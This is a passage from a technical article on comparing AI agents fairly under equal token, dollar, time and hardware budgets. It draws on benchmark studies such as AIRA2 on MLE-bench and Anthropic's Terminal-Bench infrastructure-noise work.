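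Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents may use more compute because they take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and not because they spend more on the same task relative to the human cost. In AISI's March tests, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which is probably well below what an expert would charge for 14 hours.

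### When the score curves cross

Giving every agent the same budget is fair, but the result may hold only at that budget. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million, while agent B solves 30% and 60%. A leads by 10 points at the smaller budget but trails by 10 at the larger. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, the agents score the same at about 3.2 million tokens.

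In the AISI data, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, and neither approach was always better. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them solved the task. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks solved at the study's full budget.

| Benchmark | Ten short runs overtake at (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs |
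|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 23,000 | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 219,000 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | 5–10 million | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 67.3 | 70.1 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, one long run did better with a budget of 10 million tokens, but ten short runs were slightly ahead at 30 million. On HealthBench, extra tokens within a run barely helped, while fresh attempts helped a lot. A user could benefit from those attempts only with some way of recognising the best answer.

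A low budget can hide part of a newer model's lead over older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while the newer ones mostly kept gaining as the budget grew. Splitting the budget into short runs also tends to shrink the lead, because newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. This second trend was weakest on SWE-Bench Pro, and all of these patterns are imprecise because they come from six models.

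Score curves for different models don't always cross. In the data behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. Curves plotted in dollars might still cross, since smaller models usually cost less per token.

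### Comparing whole curves

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score, as does Brown in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Readers can then compare two curves at a fixed budget or at a fixed score. In the invented example above, B leads by 10 points at 10 million tokens. To solve half the tasks, A needs 10 million tokens and B needs about 4.6 million. The fixed-score comparison is often more useful to a buyer with a target score.

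Whether an agent's score is still rising at the largest budget tested also matters. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase. An agent that goes from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million is gaining 10 points per tenfold increase, so its score at 10 million is a lower bound. They treat anything under 1 point as nearly flat. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the study's limit, as were all ten that AISI tested on its cybersecurity tasks.

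Researchers can use the same set of runs to compare different budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, replays finished runs as if they had stopped at $0.80. Higher spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive investigations.

A replay may misjudge agents that pace themselves, because they may work differently when little of their budget is left. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) doubled the real limit on output tokens but left the old one in the instructions. The agent passed all four runs, compared with one of eight on the same tasks under the old limit, so the stated limit made little difference there. Because there were so few runs, rerunning some tasks at a lower limit and comparing the results with the replay would still be sensible.

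Some tasks have no pass mark, only a score that can keep improving. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compare agents on such tasks with Elo ratings. For each token budget, they take the best solution found so far, record which of two solutions to the same task is better, and fit ratings to the results. This lets them combine tasks scored on different scales.

The method has a useful reference line. Suppose one side makes n independent attempts and the other m, with no ties. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first side are n to m. A rating difference of D corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400), which gives

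$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)$$

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore raises the rating by 400 points on any such task. An agent whose rating rises faster than this is building on its earlier work, while one whose rating rises more slowly would do better to start again.

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code, each with its developer's model, on 14 tasks with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents beat the reference line at smaller budgets, but all four were below it on the pooled tasks at the largest budgets. The agents' ranking also differed between benchmarks.

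On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. A 264-point lead means winning about 82% of direct comparisons. The best split varies by agent and task, so a plain agent used as a baseline for a new search procedure should be tested with a few sessions as well as one.

### Reading a cost-accuracy frontier

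When each agent has only one score and one cost, researchers can plot the two against each other. The *cost-accuracy frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier, contains the agents that no other agent beats on both score and cost. In the HumanEval results, LATS is far off the frontier, and retry is off it because warming solved more problems for less money.

Using warming on a random 76% of the problems and escalation on the rest would cost $1.93, the same as a single GPT-4 attempt, and would solve about 91.2% of all the problems, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. *AI agents that matter* draws the frontier as straight lines between the best agents and leaves out any that fall below, so it excludes GPT-4 even though no cheaper agent scored higher. This rule makes sense for a large number of similar tasks, but less for a buyer who can use only one agent.

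An agent can also reach the frontier by luck. LDB with GPT-4 scored 0.1 points higher than warming, a difference of less than one problem, and cost $3.91 more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested the 35 steps from one frontier agent to the next more expensive one on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For 27 of them, the data were not enough to show that the extra money bought higher accuracy.

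On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the top run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved 14.6 percentage points fewer tasks, but with only 48 tasks the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two may still differ, and a gap of this size would matter a great deal if it were real. A team with a large backlog could reasonably test both agents on more tasks before paying five times as much. On a programming benchmark with 307 tasks, all four steps were significant.

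Srinivasan and Menzies also looked for a cheaper way to choose among many agents. Successive halving did best. It gives each agent the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. In a replay of old SWE-bench results, it met their selection target for 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. The target was lenient, accepting any affordable agent that wasn't significantly worse than the best affordable one. The method's advantage also shrank when the cost of each task wasn't known in advance.

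### Tokens, attempts, steps and dollars

Matching one unit of spending usually leaves the others unmatched.

| Unit | What an equal limit fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The amount of text the model reads and writes | The mix of new, repeated and written text; the price per token; paid tools |
| Attempts | The number of candidate solutions | The work that goes into each |
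| Steps | The number of actions | The tokens used for each action |
| Dollars | The bill at a given date's prices | The computation behind it; discounts; how the bill was calculated |

Papers often limit the number of steps for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tests limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps, and separately varies how many earlier screenshots the model sees at each step, from none to eight. Each screenshot adds tokens, so two agents with the same step limit can use very different numbers of tokens.

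Token counts may not be comparable across scaffolds or models. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, each scaffold counts steps and tokens in its own way, so comparisons between scaffolds are only approximate. Comparing models is also difficult because their token prices differ. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Astra scored higher with fewer tokens, but the counts alone don't show which model cost less.

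*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures runs in total tokens rather than hours because several agents working in parallel can use much more computation than one agent in the same time.

Two agents can use similar numbers of new tokens but differ widely in cost. In 24-hour runs with GLM 5.2, Malena and AiScientist processed similar amounts of new input and output, but Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that Malena's model calls cost $12.12 per run and AiScientist's $1.95. Nearly all of the difference comes from cached tokens, which are earlier parts of a conversation that the scaffold sends again and the provider processes at a discount. Malena had about ten times as many because its single session sends the whole history with each call, while AiScientist regularly starts new, shorter conversations.

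Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. One session of 100 calls and ten sessions of 10 calls both add 100,000 new tokens, but the single session resends 4.95 million old tokens, while the ten sessions resend only 450,000. If the resent tokens are cached and cost a tenth as much as new ones, the single session costs about four times as much as the ten combined.

A weighted token budget can account for the different prices of different types of token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 5 million weighted tokens, counting an output token as two, a new input token as one and a cached token as a tenth. It also sets a 10-hour limit. The weights only approximate what a particular provider charges, but they are less misleading than counting all tokens equally.

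Malena and AiScientist were much closer in total cost than in model cost. Adding $24 to $85 for 24 hours of GPU rental reduces the sixfold difference in model cost to a 12% to 39% difference in total cost. A buyer who already owns the hardware would care more about the model cost.

Dollar figures can be wrong as well as out of date. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from the token records. One run's cost fell from the published $489.29 to $41.76, a factor of 11.7, because of how the leaderboard had counted cached tokens. Running only medium-difficulty tasks, a common way to save money, also understated the cost of the full SWE-bench set by 20.4%.

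The choice of unit can change which agents look efficient. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that tokens and dollars were related to accuracy in different ways on CORE-Bench. *AI agents that matter* recommends choosing the unit to suit the purpose. Buyers need the cost in dollars at current prices, while a measure of computation is better for researchers studying models because it doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices.

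### How much scaffolds affect efficiency

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard to compare the accuracy different scaffolds achieve at a given cost. The data cover 18 models, often run in both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. By their estimate, the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases would save as much as two years of falling prices.

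On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis for science, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate, but on GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some scaffolds may work best with small budgets and others with large ones, in which case their curves would cross.

The hundredfold figure is an extreme case measured against one general-purpose scaffold, and a specialised scaffold may be tuned so closely to its benchmark that its advantage wouldn't carry over to other work. The costs also come from a leaderboard on which Srinivasan and Menzies found an error of more than tenfold. An accounting error of that size might explain part of the gap, but it couldn't explain all of it.

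### Choosing the limit

The purpose of a comparison determines which budgets matter. A company choosing a coding assistant can test budgets only up to the most it would pay per task. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to test budgets as high as a well-funded attacker would spend.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a limit using the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With independent retries and a reliable check, this cost stays the same however many retries the agent gets. At a success rate of p = 0.3, it averages 3.3 attempts per solved task. In real runs, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because agents had time to finish, and later rose as they spent more on attempts that were making no progress. The budget where it is lowest is reasonable for everyday use. This budget may differ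 between two agents, so a comparison should cover both budgets.

A token limit that is too tight can waste money. In the power electronics study, a locally run model with a limit of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs, because it usually ran out of tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62 runs, and the energy used per solved task fell at least eightfold.

If one agent reaches the budget limit far more often than another, their scores may mostly reflect where the limit was set. Counting the runs that end at the limit is an easy way to check for this. When McFadyen and colleagues tested agents without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, compared with none on HealthBench.

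Researchers also spend money before the test begins. *AI agents that matter* describes a one-time automatic search for shorter prompts on a question-answering benchmark, which cut the cost of each later question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search paid for itself after about 1,350 questions. That makes it worthwhile for a product that answers millions of questions, but on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, reporting only the cost per task would make the tuned agent look cheaper than it was.

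## Matching running time and hardware

An agent on MLE-bench uses computing time to run the programs it writes, as well as tokens to write them. Most papers set a wall-clock limit on this time. A 24-hour limit fixes how long the agent can work, but how many ideas it can try depends on the hardware.

### From hours to experiments

Suppose training one candidate program takes three hours on one GPU. The table shows what an agent can do with different machines and time limits. *GPU-hours* are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run.

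| Setup | GPU-hours | Programs tried | Longest chain of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU for 24 hours | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 GPUs for 24 hours | 192 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 GPUs for 3 hours | 24 | 8 | 1 |

The first two setups have the same time limit, but the second allows eight times as many experiments. The first and third have the same GPU-hours, but the agent in the third has to start all eight programs before it sees any results. Matching GPU-hours therefore equalizes the number of experiments, but it can prevent an agent from using early results to choose later experiments.

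How much computation a GPU-hour provides depends on the GPU. *AgentSSL* (2026), which tests whether agents can use unlabelled data, gives each run on its larger datasets 15 GPU-hours on either an H100 or an RTX 6000 Blackwell. GPU memory also limits which models an agent can use, since a large model may fit on an H200 with 141 GB but not on the 24 GB A10 that MLE-bench recommends. CPUs load and prepare the data, so a fast GPU can sit idle if there are too few of them. Chan and colleagues also saw agents overload the machine's main memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early.

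Some setups also limit how long each command can run. Meta's agent AIRA2 allows each program to run for up to nine hours. In a chemistry competition, it added a second prediction target to its model and the validation score fell. The agent saw in the logs that training had taken only 15 minutes and that the model was still improving, so it trained a larger model for longer and scored well enough for a medal. A short limit on each command might have forced it to abandon the idea.

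Running more workers on the same machine doesn't add computing power. Brilliantov and colleagues gave every agent one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. Three separate Malena sessions on one such machine won medals in 52.4% of runs on the 14 harder competitions, no better than the 55.7% for a single session.

Agents may also use much less time than they are allowed. In Chan and colleagues' tests, MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to keep improving for 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model until the time ran out or it had produced 500 candidates. When the team extended the time limit to 100 hours, they also raised the candidate limit to 5,000, so the longer run differed in more than time.

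In *Praxist*, the agent could run up to eight experiments at once on MLE-bench, each on its own H100, for 24 hours per competition (36 hours for five of them). That allows 192 GPU-hours for a 24-hour competition, eight times the recommended amount. *Praxist* describes these figures as ceilings and reports that the competitions took about 1,157.5 hours in total. Because the number of busy GPUs varied, neither the ceilings nor the total running time shows how much computation the agent used.

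Extra hardware helps only if the agent can use it. AIDE with GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU (medals in 9.1% of competitions) as with one (8.7%), and a second GPU brought no clear improvement. Some newer agents can spread their work over many GPUs.

### AIRA2's headline result

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent. A central program keeps a collection of solutions and ranks them by score. Whenever one of its eight workers is free, the program picks one or two solutions, favouring the better ones, and has the worker improve or combine them. Each worker is an agent with its own H200 GPU, 12 processor cores and 120 GB of memory. Workers don't wait for one another, so a slow experiment delays only the worker running it.

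The paper uses 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of them of medium complexity, with three runs of each. Its headline result is a mean percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent, the best competing agent. The table compares that result with other versions of AIRA2 and the one-GPU agents that the paper lists with Gemini 3.0.

| Agent | Model | GPUs | Percentile rank | Medal rate (%) |
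|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 | 8 | 81.5 | 72.2 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 | 8 | 71.8 | 57.8 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 | 4 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 56.8 | 41.1 |
| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 1 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 64.1 | 57.8 |
| MARS | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
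| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3.0 | 1 | 39.5 | 25.8 |

With eight GPUs, replacing Gemini 3.1 with Gemini 3.0 lowered AIRA2's percentile rank by 9.7 points. Going from eight GPUs to one lowered it by another 15. Four GPUs did almost as well as eight, so most of the benefit of extra GPUs comes from the first few.

On one GPU with Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 is 12.8 points behind FM-Agent 2.0 and 7.3 behind MLEvolve. It is too close to MARS and PiEvolve to rank the three, given its standard error of 3.8 points. All four won medals more often than AIRA2. AIRA2 is clearly ahead only of AIRA-dojo, an earlier agent by some of the same researchers. The paper therefore doesn't show that AIRA2's search method is better than those of its strongest rivals when each agent has one GPU.

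This comparison is still approximate, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the rival agents' scores from published results. Those agents ran on various machines under different rules about data and outside knowledge. CobraAgent, for example, is apparently the DALPHA entry described earlier, whose team used two very different GPUs.

The models and running times may not match the table either. OpenAI's copy of the leaderboard lists MLEvolve at 12 hours, while the AIRA2 paper puts MLEvolve's score in the 24-hour column. The leaderboard also lists the older Gemini-2.5-Pro as the model for Famou-Agent 2.0, which seems to be FM-Agent 2.0 under another name. If the paper used these runs, both agents did better than AIRA2's one-GPU version, MLEvolve in less time and FM-Agent 2.0 with an older model.

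The most useful missing run is AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 on one GPU, which would be a closer match for CobraAgent. The paper's results table doesn't include it, but a formula that the team fitted to their data gives a rough estimate. For N workers with one GPU each and t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

$$P(N,t)=100\,\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=\alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

β (4.854) describes how well the agent uses extra workers, and the team assumed it does not change with the model. For Gemini 3.1, they estimated α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481 from runs with one and two workers. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the paper's results, the formula gives about 69 for one worker after 24 hours, while CobraAgent scored 72.7.

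For eight workers at 24 hours, the formula gives 82, close to the real score of 81.5. At 3 hours it gives 62, almost 10 points too low. The estimate of 69 can't show which agent is better on one GPU, but it suggests that most or all of AIRA2's 8.8-point lead over CobraAgent depends on the additional GPUs.

### The same comparison at 24 GPU-hours

Eight GPUs running for 3 hours use as many GPU-hours as one GPU running for 24. In 3 hours on eight GPUs, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 reached a percentile rank of 71.7, one point below CobraAgent's 72.7. One caption in the paper describes AIRA2 as surpassing the strongest rivals at 24 GPU-hours, but the main text more accurately describes it as matching them. With Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 scored 59.9, below FM-Agent 2.0 and MLEvolve and narrowly below MARS.

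The medal rates are much further apart. At 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 won medals in 54.4% of runs and CobraAgent in 78.9%. CobraAgent also leads after 24 hours of running time, with medals in about 71 of 90 runs compared with AIRA2's 65. That difference may be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the headline. AIRA2 won gold much more often (41.1% of runs compared with 16.7%), so the choice between the two agents depends partly on whether a user cares more about winning any medal or winning gold.

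Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank because medals don't measure progress below the bronze threshold. If an agent rises from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard competition, its medal rate doesn't change. This is a reasonable argument for using percentile rank to study an agent's progress, but a reader comparing agents should see both measures.

The paper also compares AIRA2 with itself at equal GPU-hours. With Gemini 3.0, eight GPUs for 3 hours scored 3.1 points more than one GPU for 24 hours, a gap smaller than either score's standard error. The reported gap grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. A single GPU would need 96 and 144 hours to reach those totals, longer than the 72-hour runs the paper describes. The team concludes that working in parallel makes the search more efficient as well as faster, because it explores a wider variety of solutions.

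The best evidence for the search method comes from a version with eight GPUs but no sharing of solutions. Each worker started every attempt from scratch, and the system submitted the solution with the best validation score. This version reached 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, while the full agent reached 71.8 and 76.0. The model and hardware were the same, so it is reasonable to credit the differences of 7.8 and 10.8 points to building on earlier solutions. One GPU with sharing reached 63.5 after 72 hours, about the same as eight GPUs without it.

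The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C, among workers:

$$N^*=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma C}{\beta}}$$

For Gemini 3.0, where γ is 2.631, the rule gives about four workers running for six hours each on a budget of 24 GPU-hours. The predicted score is 61, compared with 60 for eight workers and 57 for one. The team says the rule applies to AIRA2's design, not to parallel agents in general. The differences are small, but they show that a comparison at equal GPU-hours can still favour one agent if the split between workers and running time suits it better.

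There is a good case for the paper's headline comparison. The rivals used several different models, so no single model would have matched them all. Six of them, including CobraAgent, FM-Agent 2.0 and MLEvolve, came out after the team had developed and tested AIRA2. AIRA2 also held out 20% of its training data to choose among solutions, which probably lowered its scores. The paper states how many GPUs each agent used, and acknowledges that AIRA2 isn't optimised for compute efficiency and may not be the best choice on a single GPU.

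Whether the comparison is fair depends on the claim. For someone with eight GPUs who needs a result by tomorrow, an agent that can use all eight has an advantage over one that leaves seven idle. The headline result supports the claim that AIRA2 is the better complete system in that situation. Showing that it has the better search method would require giving the rivals eight GPUs too, for example by running eight copies of MLEvolve and submitting the solution with the best validation score.

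The choice of competitions also affects how much hardware matters. With Gemini 3.0 and eight GPUs, AIRA2's percentile rank on a question-answering competition rose from 49 after 3 hours to 97 after 24. On a vaccine stability competition, it was already 100 after 3 hours, and on a toxic comments competition, it stayed near 8 even after 72. The 22 Lite competitions have 158 GB of data, compared with 3.3 TB for all 75, so hardware differences may matter less in a paper that reports only Lite.

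### Memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench

Hardware can change scores even when agents don't train models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cloud cluster, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

The cause was how the cluster enforced each task's recommended memory and processors. A container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Although both setups followed the same written specification, the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

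Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from strictly enforced resource limits to no limits. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in the success rate was small enough to be explained by chance. Most of the agents that crashed under strict enforcement had been heading for a wrong answer anyway.

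Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, as agents solved tasks that they couldn't solve before. On a task about fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. With tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with or without tight limits, so a memory limit can change which model looks better.

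Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest configurations, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hadn't tested other companies' models rigorously. The company suggests treating leads below 3 points with scepticism until the configurations match. That threshold is a rule of thumb from a few experiments, and the effect could be larger on tasks that need more memory.

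In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2 and found that pass@1 rose by roughly 5–10% across models. They note that most developers publish scores from runs with these limits, while the published scores for Qwen models come from runs without them. A table that mixes the two kinds of score would give Qwen an advantage.

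Time limits can create large differences between scaffolds. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds running GPT 5.4 closed when they allowed more time. With GPT 5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. The slower scaffolds could solve most of the same tasks but needed longer. At the default limit, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time, and for some scaffolds the share was about 68%.

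A slow connection to the model also uses up the time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though it didn't measure the effect. Outside evaluators who call a model over the internet can't easily prevent these delays, so a company that can prevent them by running its own model on dedicated machines may have a small advantage in its own tests.

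Benchmark maintainers have tried two ways of setting better limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found the limits that were too tight and raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This leaves enough room for the reference solution, but an agent may find another correct solution that needs more. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The team also treats any change in resources as a new version of the benchmark and requires agents to be run again.

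A slow agent and a fast one can get the same score under a generous time limit, so a user who needs an answer within 20 minutes would learn more from a score measured with a 20-minute limit.

### Running the same code on four processors

In some benchmarks, agents have to make software run faster, so the machine directly affects the grade. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested three of these benchmarks without running any agents. For each of 740 tasks, they remeasured the reference patch (an expert's change meant to speed up the program) on four types of Google Cloud machine.

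All four machines had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but they used different processors, two generations each from Intel and AMD. The team ran every patch three times on each machine and checked whether it still met the benchmark's rule for a valid speed-up.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Valid in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
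| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf did worst because its reference patches barely change the running time. Its measurements varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but even a small variation can turn a 0.03% improvement into a slowdown. GSO's patches usually produce a large improvement, but its stricter rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast. Many patches that were faster on every machine therefore still failed the rule on at least one.

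Passing all 12 runs is a demanding standard, and a task that fails once may still be useful. The study doesn't show how often changing machines would reorder the agents on a leaderboard. But listing the number of processors and the amount of memory isn't enough for these benchmarks, since both were the same throughout the study. Researchers should measure every agent's patch on the same type of processor, and rerun the original program and the reference patch there too.

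### What to fix and record

A matched comparison needs the same limits for every agent and a record of what each run actually used.

| Condition | Fix for every agent | Record for every run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Total limit and limit on each command | Time used, time spent waiting for the model, and whether the run hit a limit |
| GPUs | Type, memory and number | GPU-hours used and number of jobs running at once |
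| Processors and memory | Processor type, cores, guaranteed memory and the limit for killing a run | Peak memory and any kills |
| Sharing | Number of runs per machine | Machine, date and time of day |
| Faults | Which failures count and which allow a rerun | Number of failures of each kind |

Researchers need to decide which failed runs will count before the runs start. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up whole applications, excludes runs interrupted by an outside service or the infrastructure, but counts runs in which the system kills the agent's own program for using too much memory. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever the cause, so that nobody can raise a score by leaving out failed runs. Excluding outside faults comes closer to measuring the agent's ability, but counting every failure is harder to abuse. If researchers publish the number of failures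 of each kind, readers can see how much the choice of rule matters.

Researchers with several kinds of machine can divide each agent's runs evenly among them and alternate the agents over the day. If one agent gets all the newer GPUs, researchers can't later separate the effect of its ability from that of the hardware. Timing the same short training job on each type of GPU gives a rough conversion rate between them, but the rate varies with the job and can't account for models that fit in one GPU's memory but not another's.

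Agents designed for different numbers of GPUs need two comparisons, one with the same machine and time limit and one with the same GPU-hours. Saving each agent's current choice of submission every hour reduces the runs needed for the second comparison, because a 24-hour run on eight GPUs also provides the 3-hour result, which uses as many GPU-hours as 24 hours on one GPU. As with token budgets, a few separate runs at the shorter limit help check the results for agents that adjust their work to the time available.

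## Fixing data use, retraining and the final submission

Two agents with the same model, budget and machine can write equally good programs and still score differently, because one may train its final program on more data or choose better among its candidates. MLE-bench lets each agent decide how to split the labelled data, compare candidates and prepare its final submission.

### From labelled data to a submitted file

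Suppose a competition provides 10,000 labelled images. An agent trains candidate programs on 8,000 of them and scores each program on the other 2,000. After 24 hours it picks the program with the best validation score, may retrain it on all 10,000 images, and submits its predictions for the test images. Two papers can differ in how they split the images, how long the agent runs, how it scores and selects programs, whether it retrains the selected program, and what it submits.

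| Step | How two papers may differ | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Only the files provided, or outside data too | Outside data usually raises it |
| Dividing data | A small or a large validation set | A large one weakens the programs but makes the choice more reliable |
| Scoring candidates | The program reports its own score, or separate software computes it | Errors in self-reported scores usually lower it |
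| Choosing | By validation score or by test score | Choosing by test score raises it |
| Retraining | On all the labelled data, or not at all | Retraining usually raises it a little |
| Submitting | One file, or the best of several | Several files raise it |

Outside data is a particular risk on MLE-bench because many of its test sets come from Kaggle's public training data. An agent that downloads the original training file also has the answers to those test sets.

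How an agent splits the data matters, as well as how much it holds back. In the AI4Code competition, the task is to restore the order of shuffled cells in programming notebooks, some of which are edited copies of others. BenMyoung reports that the team's agent kept related notebooks on the same side of the split. A random split would put near-copies on both sides, so a program that memorised notebooks would get a misleadingly high validation score, and the agent might choose it over a better one.

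A careful validation split doesn't help if the benchmark's own split between training and test data is faulty. OpenAI acknowledges that some speakers in the speech-recognition competition appear in both the training and test data. An agent that validates its programs on new speakers is therefore using a harder test than the competition's.

Some agents use five-fold cross-validation, including those compared in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). The agent's program divides the labelled data into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part for validation. The average of the five scores is more reliable than a single score because every example is used for validation once. But five training runs take about five times as long as one, so the agent can try fewer ideas in 24 hours.

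### What retraining can add

Retraining gives the final program more examples to learn from. In many machine-learning tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, n:

$$\text{error}(n)=c\,n^{-a}$$

Going from 80% of the labelled data to all of it multiplies the error by 0.8^a. A program with a 20% error before retraining would have an error of 19.6% afterwards if a = 0.1, and 17.9% if a = 0.5. A change this size could decide a medal when many teams have similar scores, but it doesn't affect the medal rate if the program's score is far from the medal threshold.

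Retraining also has drawbacks. The agent has no labelled data left to check the result, so it has to fix the length of training in advance and may not notice if something goes wrong. If training takes three hours, the agent has to stop searching by hour 21. The agent can instead average the predictions of the five models from cross-validation. Each example then helps train four of the five models, and the agent doesn't need another training run.

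AIRA2 did not retrain its final programs on the 20% of labelled data it had held out. Its rivals could use all of the data, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their comparison conservative. There is no standard number of points to add to AIRA2's score to correct for this, because the value of extra examples varies between competitions.

Researchers can measure the effect in their own runs by training the agent's chosen program with and without the validation data and grading both versions. This takes one more training run per competition and no extra calls to the model. They should decide beforehand which version counts, since reporting the better of the two would be another way of choosing by test score.

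### Choosing with hindsight

With *self-selection*, the agent chooses its submission without seeing any test scores. With *hindsight selection*, which Brilliantov and colleagues call oracle selection, researchers grade every candidate on the test set and report the best one.

Chance alone can produce a large selection gap. Suppose an agent has 100 programs that are all truly 80% accurate and make mistakes independently. On a validation set of 1,000 images, a program's measured accuracy typically varies by about 1.3 points. The program with the highest validation score will get about 83% on validation but about 80% on the test set. If researchers instead choose by score on a test set of the same size, they will report about 83% for a program that is no better than the rest. Real programs tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

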